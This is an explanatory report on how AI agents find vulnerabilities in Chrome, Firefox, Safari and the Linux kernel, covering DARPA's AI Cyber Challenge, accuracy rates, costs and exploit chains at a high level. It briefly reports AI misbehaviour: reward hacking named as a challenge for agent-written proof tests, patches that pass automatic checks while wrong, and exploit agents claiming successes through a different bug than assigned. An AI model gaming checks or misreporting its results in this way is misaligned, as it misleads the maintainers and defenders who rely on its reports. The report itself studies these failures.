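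A critic agent also uses these files. It has a separate context, so it doesn't start with the first agent's reasoning. The team scans the code repeatedly, because the same model can give different answers on different runs and newer models may find bugs that older ones missed. The team uses both proprietary and open-weight models.

Unlike Anthropic's agents, Chrome's search agents only read the code. They work on locked-down machines without general internet access, and they can't change the system or open files outside the source directories. An automated triage system later tries to reproduce each reported bug by running the proof of concept on the affected operating systems and browser versions. Restricting the agents this way is safer, but an agent that can't run the browser can't correct a mistaken theory the way Big Sleep did with SQLite, so the critic probably has more errors to catch.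 Google says the scaffold produced fewer false positives than its earlier methods but gives no rate.

Big Sleep, which earlier found bugs in V8 and Chrome's graphics code, is now part of Chrome's development process. Every 24 hours, it and another agent check new code changes. Its 2024 search of SQLite also started from a recent change.

### Why memory errors are easy to confirm

Triaging a single Chrome security report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer. At that rate, an agent whose reports are usually false can take up more of developers' time than it saves.

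For memory-safety bugs, a sanitizer filters out most false reports. If an agent claims that an input makes the program write outside a buffer, anyone can run that input on a build with AddressSanitizer. If the agent has misread the code, the sanitizer reports nothing. Carlini and colleagues say that they sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all were real. In FFmpeg, a video library, several hundred runs with Mythos Preview had produced no false positives.

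A sanitizer report still doesn't prove that a bug is a vulnerability. An agent might write a test that causes a real memory error by calling an internal function with values no attacker could send. *AnyPoC* (2026), which proposes using tests written by agents to check their bug reports automatically, lists reward hacking as a challenge, meaning that a model may find a way to pass the check without demonstrating the bug it described. This is a more deliberate version of the problem Naptime had with its stray assertion.

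### Why logic bugs are harder

Sanitizers don't help with logic bugs such as Chrome's old file-reading flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can often tell what code is supposed to do, for example that a login function should admit only authorised users. But they acknowledge that their nearly perfect way of checking the model's reports doesn't work for logic bugs.

Researchers can build a substitute if they know what a successful attack would do. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) does this for several types of bug in JavaScript packages, rather than accepting the agent's own claim of success. To prove that a package lets an attacker read files outside its folder, the agent has to read a file that the researchers planted there and print its contents. To prove code injection, it has to make the package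 call a marker function.

A file planted outside the sandbox would be a good test for a bug like Chrome's, but a flaw that leaked one site's cookies to another would need a planted cookie and a different check. Logic bugs often involve an outcome that nobody thought to test for.

Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a scaffold from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that looks for missing permission checks and dangerous data flows. Several agents judge each suspected flaw, with settings that make their reasoning more varied. Another agent combines their opinions and classes the flaw as confirmed, disproven or rejected. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every confirmed flaw and discard those they can't. The consultants' test is stronger evidence than the agents' verdict, because agents that share a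 model may make the same mistakes.

### How often the reports are right

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The sample was small compared with the thousands of findings still waiting for review.

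In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on a larger sample of 1,752 open-source bugs that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, found that 90.6% were valid but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings, so nearly a third of the valid bugs were less serious than the model had estimated. The two samples may contain different kinds of bugs, but the larger one is a better guide, and it makes the April agreement look optimistic. The model's perfect record on Firefox also didn't extend to this sample, in which 9.4% of the bugs were invalid. Some of the difference may come from bugs that a sanitizer can't confirm.

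Elsewhere, the share of reports that are confirmed varies widely. Lbath and colleagues cite figures from about 5% in 2025 for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, to 97% for wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Anyone could send curl a report without testing the claim first. By 2026, curl's maintainer said the project was receiving many good reports. High accuracy doesn't require a restricted model. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports from a published scaffold running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on one production codebase proved true.

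These percentages cover only the bugs that agents reported. Nobody knows how many they missed in the same code, and a strict judge can improve the percentage while discarding real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes an Android kernel driver in which a user could supply a negative number that turned into a large positive limit and caused an overflow. A nearby check made the code look safe. Both an earlier filter based on a language model and human reviewers dismissed the warning, although the vendor had already patched the bug. The paper adds that a model writing a test harness could make the same mistake by allowing only the values it believed possible, and the test would then appear to confirm that the code was safe. In the paper's experiments, filters that let a language model decide missed confirmed bugs with every model tested.

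## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show about isolation code?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its AI Cyber Challenge with the health research agency ARPA-H from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, prove each one with an input that triggered it, and write a patch. Nobody could help a system once a round had begun. DARPA planted bugs in the software, so it could count the ones that the systems missed.

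The contest is good evidence about automated bug-finding in general but much weaker evidence about finding bugs in isolation code, because only one of its scored targets, the Linux kernel in the 2024 semifinal, enforces an isolation boundary.

### The final and its scoring

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the organisers' records and the code of all seven systems. They count 48 scored challenges, built from 24 projects written in C or Java. Systems had to search a whole codebase in 16 challenges, while in the other 32 they received a recent change and had to find what it had broken. Every scored challenge came with fuzzing harnesses, so the systems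 didn't have to write their own.

Systems earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a bug and up to 6 for a correct patch. A patch had to stop every triggering input that any team had submitted for that bug, which caught fixes that blocked only one route to it. Systems could also earn a point for judging whether a warning from another tool was genuine, and up to 7 for correctly linking an input, a patch and a warning about the same bug. They lost points for wrong links. The value of a submission fell over time, reaching half at the deadline.

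The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. Most maintainers would be less forgiving if half the bug reports they received were wrong.

The competition also required less proof than is usual in isolation research, and nobody had to write an exploit. According to *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), an account by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, any input that made the program crash, hang or run out of memory counted.

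### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, designed Atlantis to include any technique that could find something the others missed. Several bug-finding modules ran independently and passed promising inputs to one another. Some were fuzzers, some used language models to write inputs, and some calculated which input values would send the program down a particular branch. Eight differently designed patching agents worked on the bugs, and Atlantis stopped at the first patch that passed its checks.

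Trail of Bits, a New York security company, gave Buttercup a much more rigid plan. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used a language model only where conventional tools weren't good enough. They avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they thought a mid-tier model could handle a well-defined subtask.

Theori's RoboDuck was closer to the scaffolds of 2026. Language models and a static analyser (a tool that checks code without running it) listed suspected bugs, and a model ranked them by confidence. Agents tried to construct an input that reached the suspect code, then one that triggered the bug. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a bug it had failed to trigger, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes.

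BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug, is a useful comparison because fuzzers did nearly all its searching. Its models mainly wrote starting inputs and patches.

| System | Final score | Points for triggering bugs | Points for patches | Accuracy penalty | Computing | Model credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
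| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | $38,700 | $1,100 |

BugBuster came second at triggering bugs and spent hardly anything on models. Its patch score is so low because a software fault kept it from submitting patches properly.

### What drove the scores

Zhang and colleagues found that stability and accuracy decided the order of the finalists, so the table should not be read as a ranking of designs. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup stopped working after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth, and Atlantis built up most of its lead after that. Another finalist, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single bug, ran out of resources and crashed. Buttercup finished second because RoboDuck lost more points to accuracy penalties. Without the penalties, RoboDuck would have had about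 227 points and Buttercup 220.

The Java challenges give a slightly fairer comparison, since the organisers released nearly all of them while most systems were still running. RoboDuck earned the most points there for triggering bugs, 31.6 to Atlantis's 27.0. But Atlantis had failed to run on one of the Java projects, so even this doesn't settle whether an agent-first design finds more. (Taesoo Kim, the study's last author, also led the paper describing Atlantis. The scores themselves come from the organisers.)

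Many of the planted bugs were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on each vulnerable harness for up to six hours, with 16 processor cores, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C. The organisers had made some bugs easy to find in order to test patching instead. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the maintainer of curl, one of the targets, called the flaws planted in his project "rather straight forward". Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

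The contest systems also found 22 bugs that the fuzzer had missed, probably because of their language models. All the systems used a similar fuzzer as a baseline, and one that added only language models to it found several of these bugs. Triggering some of the bugs required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with a particular structure inside it. In other cases, the program decoded or decompressed the input before it reached the faulty code, so random changes to the input seldom helped. A model could read the decoding step and work backwards. Fifteen of the 22 bugs were in challenges that supplied a recent code change, the same kind of clue that led Big Sleep to its first SQLite bug.

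Two bugs in curl that nobody found required the system to encrypt or scramble data exactly. The models kept making mistakes in this calculation, which a tool could have done for them.

### 70 planted bugs or 63?

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. On stage in August 2025, DARPA gave the total as 70, which made the shares 77% and 61%, and those figures are still in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The organisers later reviewed the total and corrected it to 63, according to an editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The study also counts 63, leaving out five unscored challenges that had no harnesses. Those challenges might account for the difference, but DARPA's note gives no reason for the correction.

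The systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and patched 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The corrected announcement mistakenly describes 68% as the share of "vulnerabilities identified" that the systems patched.

DARPA also announced 18 real bugs that nobody had planted. That number grew as people examined the submissions. Zhang and colleagues list 25, in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of them. Woeste of OSTIF, a non-profit that helped report the bugs to maintainers, says in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27. Not all of them were security problems. The Apache POI project, which maintains a library for office documents, tells users to expect any type of error when processing a file, so an input that causes an error doesn't break the project's rules. Only two of the 25 bugs that Zhang and colleagues list were buffer overflows, and many of the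 Java bugs exhausted memory.

The patches also deserve some caution. In a laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a triggering input for each planted bug. Of its 53 patches, 20 passed every automatic check but were found to be wrong when people reviewed them. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Others stopped the crash but left the underlying bug in place, so a defender who trusted the tests would have left a flaw that attackers could use. The best contest systems did better, with about 84% of Atlantis's patches and 79% of Buttercup's counted as accurate, compared with 32% of RoboDuck's.

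### What it cost

The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, less than a quarter of it on models. DARPA's widely repeated figure of $152 per task covers any successful submission, including a judgement on someone else's warning. Dividing the total spending by the 72 distinct bugs DARPA counted, both planted and real, gives about $5,000 per bug. This average is crude because the seven systems searched the same code and often found the same bugs, but it is closer to what a maintainer would want to know.

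Trail of Bits' director of research and development has since told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or more searching with Claude and find little of value. The former finalists say their own tools are much cheaper. That may be true for a small project, but Trail of Bits' tool, Buttercup, cost $39,600 to run in the final, and more than half of that went to Anthropic's models.

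### The kernel in the semifinal

The five targets in the August 2024 semifinal were the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Tika. Across all five, the systems found 22 of 59 planted bugs.

The organisers had released a sample kernel problem that spring, based on a real flaw from 2021. Linux can exchange encryption keys with other machines in a cluster. The kernel used one length in the incoming message to allocate a buffer and another to copy the key, without checking that the two agreed, so a message could make it write past the end of the buffer. Team Atlanta pointed out that a researcher had found this flaw by reading the code with the help of a search tool, but that triggering it was harder. The cluster protocol had to be running first, and the lengths had to be set to specific values. Team Atlanta put most of its engineering effort into the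 kernel, and its system eventually found and patched the sample bug.

It did not repeat this in the competition itself. DARPA (2024) reported at least one discovery in every target, and lkmidas says that 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a kernel bug, so Team Atlanta's impression that no system had worked properly on the kernel was slightly too pessimistic. Based on the organisers' results chart, Wheeler (2024) wrote in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* that the tools had "struggled with the Linux kernel", which he attributed to its size.

 

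lkmidas recalls that each target in the semifinal ran for only four hours, on budgets hundreds of times smaller than the final's. A system had to build and boot a kernel of about 20 million lines before it could test anything. The semifinal is therefore weak evidence that AI can't find kernel bugs, because it mostly measured how well hurried prototypes handled a very large program.

### What the final left out

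The organisers dropped the kernel from the final. Each target in the semifinal had needed a lot of preparation, so the organisers adopted the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, for the final. Ordinary C and Java programs fit that format easily. Google (2024) had already described the kernel as "trickier" to fuzz in the contest, which is probably why they dropped it.

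Neither round had a browser or hypervisor among its scored targets. The final's targets were mostly network tools, file-format libraries and medical software. The closest to isolation code was the kernel of FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, but it was one of the five challenges that were not scored. The final also included systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux and runs with high privileges, but the Linux kernel is what isolates those services.

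A few of the contest's targets were libraries that browsers have used, such as the video decoder dav1d and the XML parser libxml2. A bug in one of these could give an attacker a foothold inside a sandboxed process, but the contest never tested whether a system could find a way out of the sandbox.

### The paid follow-up

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. The reported limit was $10,000 per project, so either several teams were paid for the same projects or the limit worked differently than reported.

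DARPA has published no breakdown of the 83, so the number in isolation code is unknown. The clearest indication is Woeste's report that 42-b3yond-6ug found twelve vulnerabilities in "the Linux kernel and related components". Some of the twelve may lie outside the kernel, and some may date from after March. Cybersecurity Dive says the team's kernel bugs could have let attackers cripple embedded devices, which sounds more like crashing a machine than taking it over.

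Theori's system, now a commercial product called Xint, has found flaws in Linux and in XNU, Apple's kernel, but neither report says how many, or whether they are among the 83. "Android" could refer to the Android kernel or to any of the ordinary software around it. Team Atlanta found bugs in U-Boot, which starts a device before the operating system loads. U-Boot matters to a device's security, but it doesn't isolate running programs from each other. Neither report names a browser or a hypervisor.

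A later discovery by Theori, one of the finalists, certainly concerns an isolation boundary. On 29 April 2026 Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Its Xint Code tool found the flaw after about an hour of scanning, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). The disclosure came after the paid phase had closed, and DARPA has not said whether its count includes the bug.

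## What has AI found in browser sandboxes?

People using language models have found hundreds of bugs in Chrome and Firefox and have publicly described a few in Safari. Only some of these bugs are sandbox escapes. A bug in the JavaScript engine usually gives an attacker control of only the renderer process, while a bug in graphics code or a file parser gives control of whichever process runs that code.

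### JavaScript engines

Big Sleep found bugs in V8 in 2025, but Google gives no count or severity for them. In May 2026, daily checks on new code by Big Sleep and a second agent, CodeMender, blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users, including a critical one. The checks cover all of Chrome, so some of these vulnerabilities were probably outside V8. The blocked bugs shouldn't appear in Chrome's published totals, which cover bugs that reached a stable release.

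OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had helped security teams find vulnerabilities in Firefox, V8 and Safari, but doesn't give their number or severity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two V8 bugs found by a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In the first, V8's compiler left out a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a script used that number as a position in an array, the compiler could wrongly assume that it was in range and drop the bounds check too. An attacker could then read or overwrite other objects in memory. Google rated the bug high severity and fixed it in July 2026 as CVE-2026-15903. It credited the report to OpenAI's Codex Security, according to a copy of the release note kept by Mondoo (2026).

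The second bug let an attacker escape the V8 heap sandbox, a region of memory inside the renderer that limits the damage from V8 bugs. Together, the two bugs give an attacker control of the renderer, and OpenAI's diagram shows the browser sandbox as a later stage. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often*, however, reported that the bugs could escape "the browser's sandbox", which would have been a much more serious result.

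Safari's engine has an inner barrier called the Gigacage. Imperva's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4* describes a bug whose effects the Gigacage contained. When a WebAssembly program enlarged its memory, Safari updated the recorded size of a buffer but left the buffer pointing at memory it had already released. An attacker would have needed another bug even to reach the rest of the renderer.

An engine bug can still do a lot of harm without a sandbox escape. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had built a chain of Safari flaws, starting with one in the JavaScript engine. The chain switched off the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. A hostile page could then read cookies and browsing history and send requests to other sites as the logged-in user, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome,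 Safari*. The attack didn't need to leave Safari's sandbox, because the browser already held this data. Apple fixed the main flaw in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2 and credited both Anthropic's researchers and Claude, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026).

### Graphics code and parsers

Big Sleep's other finds in 2025 were in Chrome's graphics code. Chrome does most of its drawing in a separate GPU process, which has a looser sandbox than a renderer because the process has to work with the graphics driver. Web pages can reach that process through interfaces such as WebGL, which draws 3D images, so a graphics bug can be part of a sandbox escape. TechRepublic's *Update Chrome Now* describes some of the WebGL flaws that Google fixed in June 2026 as sandbox escapes.

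*Journey to Root, Episode I* describes an attack that uses five vulnerabilities to get from V8 to the GPU process. The security company Calif built it in three months of part-time work, with help from Gemini, Claude and other tools. The GPU process has more access than a renderer but is still sandboxed.

Graphics code has since accounted for some of Chrome's most serious bugs. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release note for Chrome 151, lists a critical flaw in the graphics component Dawn, which didn't properly check untrusted input. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws as AI takes bug hunting* (2026) reports that five of the 21 critical bugs in the update of 1 December 2026 were in ANGLE, which translates graphics commands for different platforms. It isn't clear which of these bugs an AI model found.

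The evidence for Firefox is more detailed because Mozilla published 12 of its bug reports early. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary", so the 12 are not a representative sample. One was a 20-year-old bug in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. A lookup could make Firefox rebuild a table in memory while other code was still using an entry from the old one. Another bug, which a very small web page could trigger, overflowed a 16-bit field when an HTML table had more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed it for years. Programmers had made much the same mistake with V8's branch count and SQLite's column numbers.

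### Chrome's 13-year-old escape

The best-known AI discovery in a browser is CVE-2026-3545, the Chrome flaw that let a compromised renderer read local files through the browser process. Google's agents found it in early 2026 using Gemini. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3545* (2026) gives the cause as insufficient data validation in Navigation, the code that takes a tab from one page to another. The browser process evidently accepted some detail of a navigation from the renderer without checking it properly. Google has described the consequence as access to the user's files, not code execution outside the sandbox.

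Google fixed the flaw in March 2026, not in early May as SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports. INCIBE lists the first safe version as 145.0.7632.159, which Google announced on 3 March, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV26-194)* (2026).

The severity ratings differ too. Chrome rated the flaw high, but it scored 9.6 out of 10, or critical, on the industry's standard scale. The public description behind that score mentions only a remote attacker with a malicious web page, and omits the need to compromise the renderer first, which Google included in its later account. Chrome's descriptions of similar bugs usually state this condition, as in Red Hat's entry for another Navigation flaw, *CVE-2026-14017 chromium-browser* (2026). The 9.6 therefore probably overstates what an attacker could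 do with this bug alone.

Google hasn't explained why nobody noticed the flaw for 13 years. One likely reason is that the flaw, like other logic bugs, would have given a fuzzer no failure to report. An Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs and compared several ways of searching for them. The model found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and none by using a fuzzer.

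The researchers then told the model which rule each bug broke. With that information, code review found 20 of the 21 bugs and fuzzing found one. Knowing the rule evidently helped much more than running more inputs. In Chrome, the relevant rule is that a renderer must not choose which local files the browser process opens.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about Chrome. All 21 bugs came from a database engine and from compression and image libraries, where the rules are probably simpler than those between browser processes. Anthropic's recent models could also recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025, so the score of 11 may be too high. Recall wouldn't explain fuzzing's score of zero, since the same model ran both searches.

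### Escapes in Firefox

Mozilla began looking for sandbox escapes in small experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, before Mythos Preview was available. It calls Firefox's renderers content processes and the privileged browser process the parent. To imitate an attacker who has taken over a content process, Mozilla lets the model rewrite any Firefox code that runs only there, but the attack must work against an unmodified parent. The model can therefore test an escape without first finding a separate bug in the JavaScript engine.

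At least four of the 12 published reports involve the boundary between content processes and the parent process. In one, a content process could send a specially chosen number that the parent treated as a pointer to a JavaScript object. In two others, badly timed messages could make the parent use an object after releasing it. Mozilla says that such bugs are very hard to find with fuzzers and that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

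In the fourth report, a content process could send the parent process any image to decode as desktop wallpaper. This wasn't a memory error, and an attacker would still have needed a bug in an image decoder. But a decoder bug that would be contained in a content process could become a sandbox escape in the parent. To spot the problem, the model had to work out that the parent was handling untrusted data.

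Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing the parent process's prototypes by default. Its logs show that the models tried the same method many times and that this change stopped them.

### How many of the bugs are escapes?

Anthropic's October report has the clearest breakdown of the bugs AI found in Chrome. Google assigned CVE numbers to 62 of them and had fixed all 62 by Chrome 156, dated 20 October 2026 in IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali*. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, 21 could help an attacker take over a renderer, and Anthropic put the other 28 in neither group.

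About one bug in five was therefore a sandbox escape. That proportion may not hold for Chrome as a whole, because it depends on where Anthropic chose to look. Still, 13 escapes is a large number, since an attacker needs only one to get out of the sandbox.

Anthropic's demonstration against Chrome used four flaws. Two were in V8 and gave control of the renderer. A race condition in the code that stores web pages' cached data then leaked memory from the browser process, and a use-after-free in a login feature let the attacker's code run in that process. Opening a web page was enough to launch the Calculator app on a Mac.

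Mozilla hasn't published a similar breakdown for Firefox, and neither has Google for Chrome's much larger totals.

### The Firefox totals

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks in early 2026, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity bugs as it fixed in all of 2025.

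Mythos Preview then found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rated none critical, a rating it reserves for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. Mozilla rates a bug high if the symptoms suggest an exploitable memory error, and it usually doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker who exploited a high-severity bug in a content process would still be inside the sandbox.

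Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Mozilla's staff found 111 in addition to the 271, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third with fuzzing and other methods. Mozilla therefore found about 345 of the 423, or four fifths, using language models. Some of the outside reports may have involved AI too.

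A count of CVE numbers would miss nearly all of these findings, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under shared CVE entries. In Firefox 150, three entries cover 316 bugs.

### The Chrome totals

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. It hasn't said how many were severe, how many crossed the sandbox or how many AI found, though the individual updates give a partial count of the severe ones. By the second update of June 2026, Google had fixed 39 critical bugs that month, more than in the previous ten years, according to OpenNET's *Обновление Chrome 149.0.7827.102 с устранением 17 критических уязвимстей*. Two later updates fixed five and seven more, bringing the total for Chrome 149 to at least 51.

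The number of critical bugs is only a rough guide to the number of sandbox escapes. OpenNET describes critical bugs as ones that get past all of the browser's defences and run code outside the sandbox, but some can do this only in combination with other bugs. Of the five critical bugs in the 11 June update, four were sandbox escapes that needed an attacker already inside Chrome, according to Security Point Break's *Google Patches Five Critical Chrome Webrowser Bugs* (2026). The fifth could run an attacker's code from a web page by itself. Some escapes also have lower ratings, as the 13-year-old flaw did.

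AI's share is even harder to establish. SecurityWeek attributes all 1,072 fixes to Google's search with Gemini. Google itself claims only that models now write candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, and that this has greatly sped up fixing. Some of the bugs may have come from fuzzers or outside researchers, who by March had sent Google more reports than in all of 2025.

Google itself reported 349 of the 370 bugs fixed in the first release of Chrome 151, according to The Hacker News' *Three Recent Chrome Releases Fix 1,442 Flaws* (2026). The release note credits these bugs only to "Google", whether a model, a fuzzer or an engineer found them. The best available comparison for the share found by AI is Firefox's four fifths, but Chrome's share could be higher or lower.

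Google's credits to outside researchers probably understate AI's role. In one October update with 37 fixes, Google credited 16 to Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, but mentioned Claude in only one of those entries. *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026) lists two AI-assisted discoveries among the six critical bugs in a November update of 204 fixes. That count is best read as a minimum. In the 1 December update of 229 fixes, Ge reported ten of the 21 critical bugs, and Google didn't credit Claude with all ten.

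Most of the bugs in these large updates are memory errors. Of the 353 fixes in Chrome 156, Google labelled 163 as memory corruption and 125 as use-after-free, which together make up 82% of the total (Arghire, 2026, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*). Chrome's C++ code contains many such errors, but they are also the easiest to confirm automatically, so flaws like the 13-year-old one may be more common than their small share of the fixes suggests.

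## What has AI found in operating-system kernels?

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in October 2026 that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The company counted only flaws that its agents had turned into working exploits, so the result is easier to interpret than browser makers' totals, which rarely show how many bugs AI found or how many an attacker could use. Each flaw allows local privilege escalation, so a program with an ordinary user's rights can gain full control of the machine (root access). None would let an attacker in from the internet without another flaw, as Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out.

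### How OpenAI's agents searched Linux

Linux has more than 40 million lines of code. OpenAI's scout agents selected the security-relevant parts that low-privileged users can reach, which came to 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*. Anthropic's scaffold ranks files for the same purpose. Later agents don't look at code that a scout wrongly rejects, so the run can't have found every flaw of this kind in Linux.

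Analyst agents then read the chosen code and reported 2,308 suspected bugs within 12 hours, about one for every 1,200 lines. Triage agents tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724 of them (75%) in 30 hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

Punto Informatico is probably wrong to call the other 584 false positives. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of them came from mistaken analysis by the model. Many of the others may be real bugs that need unusual hardware or very precise timing.

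A bug that agents can reproduce may only crash the kernel. Punto Informatico counted 1,238 of the reproduced bugs that could give an attacker root access and 313 that could leak information. Exploit agents then attacked a standard desktop system with its normal protections on and produced 1,169 working root exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaks. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside kernel experts they consulted.

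Agents also wrote a patch for each flaw. They had the relevant source code and instructions to match the style of the surrounding code and look for variants of the bug. Headlines in TechRadar and The Indian Express (*OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*) credit OpenAI with patching Linux, but these patches were proposals for the kernel's maintainers to consider. OpenAI says that AI-written patches can be correct when human experts guide the revisions. That guidance matters because many of the AI-written patches that researchers examined after DARPA's contest were wrong despite passing every automatic test.

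### Why 1,169 exploits became 948 flaws

Two agents can report the same flaw from different places in the code, and each report may lead to its own exploit. OpenAI therefore grouped the 1,169 exploits by underlying flaw and counted each flaw once, which reduced the total by 221 (19%) to 948. That total also excludes flaws that only leak information or crash the machine.

OpenAI did this grouping at the end, so the earlier totals probably contain duplicates too. If the duplicate rate was similar throughout, the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities were about 1,400 different bugs. The final figure is more reliable and equals one flaw that gives root access for every 3,000 lines the agents audited, which is a lot for code that fuzzers and people have examined for years.

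By the time OpenAI finished its manual analysis, ten days after the start, 403 of the 948 already had a patch, had one in preparation or were being discussed publicly. The other 545 were apparently still unknown outside OpenAI.

The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's list prices for using its models, or about $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI valued the whole set of 948 at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on the $20,000 and $70,000 prizes that two hacking contests have paid for a Linux exploit of this type. Nobody would pay that much for all of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, the contest with the $70,000 prize offered $35,000 for second place and $17,500 for third in 2026, then closed the category. The prizes show that a single exploit used to be scarce and expensive, but they are little help in estimating what each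 would sell for when there are nearly a thousand.

### The wrong bug

In an early run, the exploit agents claimed 200 successes. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits did gain root access, but through a different zero-day from the one OpenAI had assigned.

The difference matters a lot to defenders, though not to attackers, because an exploit is evidence that a particular bug is dangerous. If the exploit is matched to the wrong bug, a harmless bug could get a high severity rating, and patching it would leave the dangerous one in place.

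OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used its assigned bug. One simple way to check is to fix the bug and run the exploit again, because an exploit that still works must be using something else. Researchers at OpenAI also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers. Their review exposed the error, which an automatic test for root access alone would have missed.

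### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

OpenAI is withholding the details of its new techniques. Anthropic has explained more fully one of its kernel discoveries, a bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Bugs like this are easier to find by reasoning than by trying random input.

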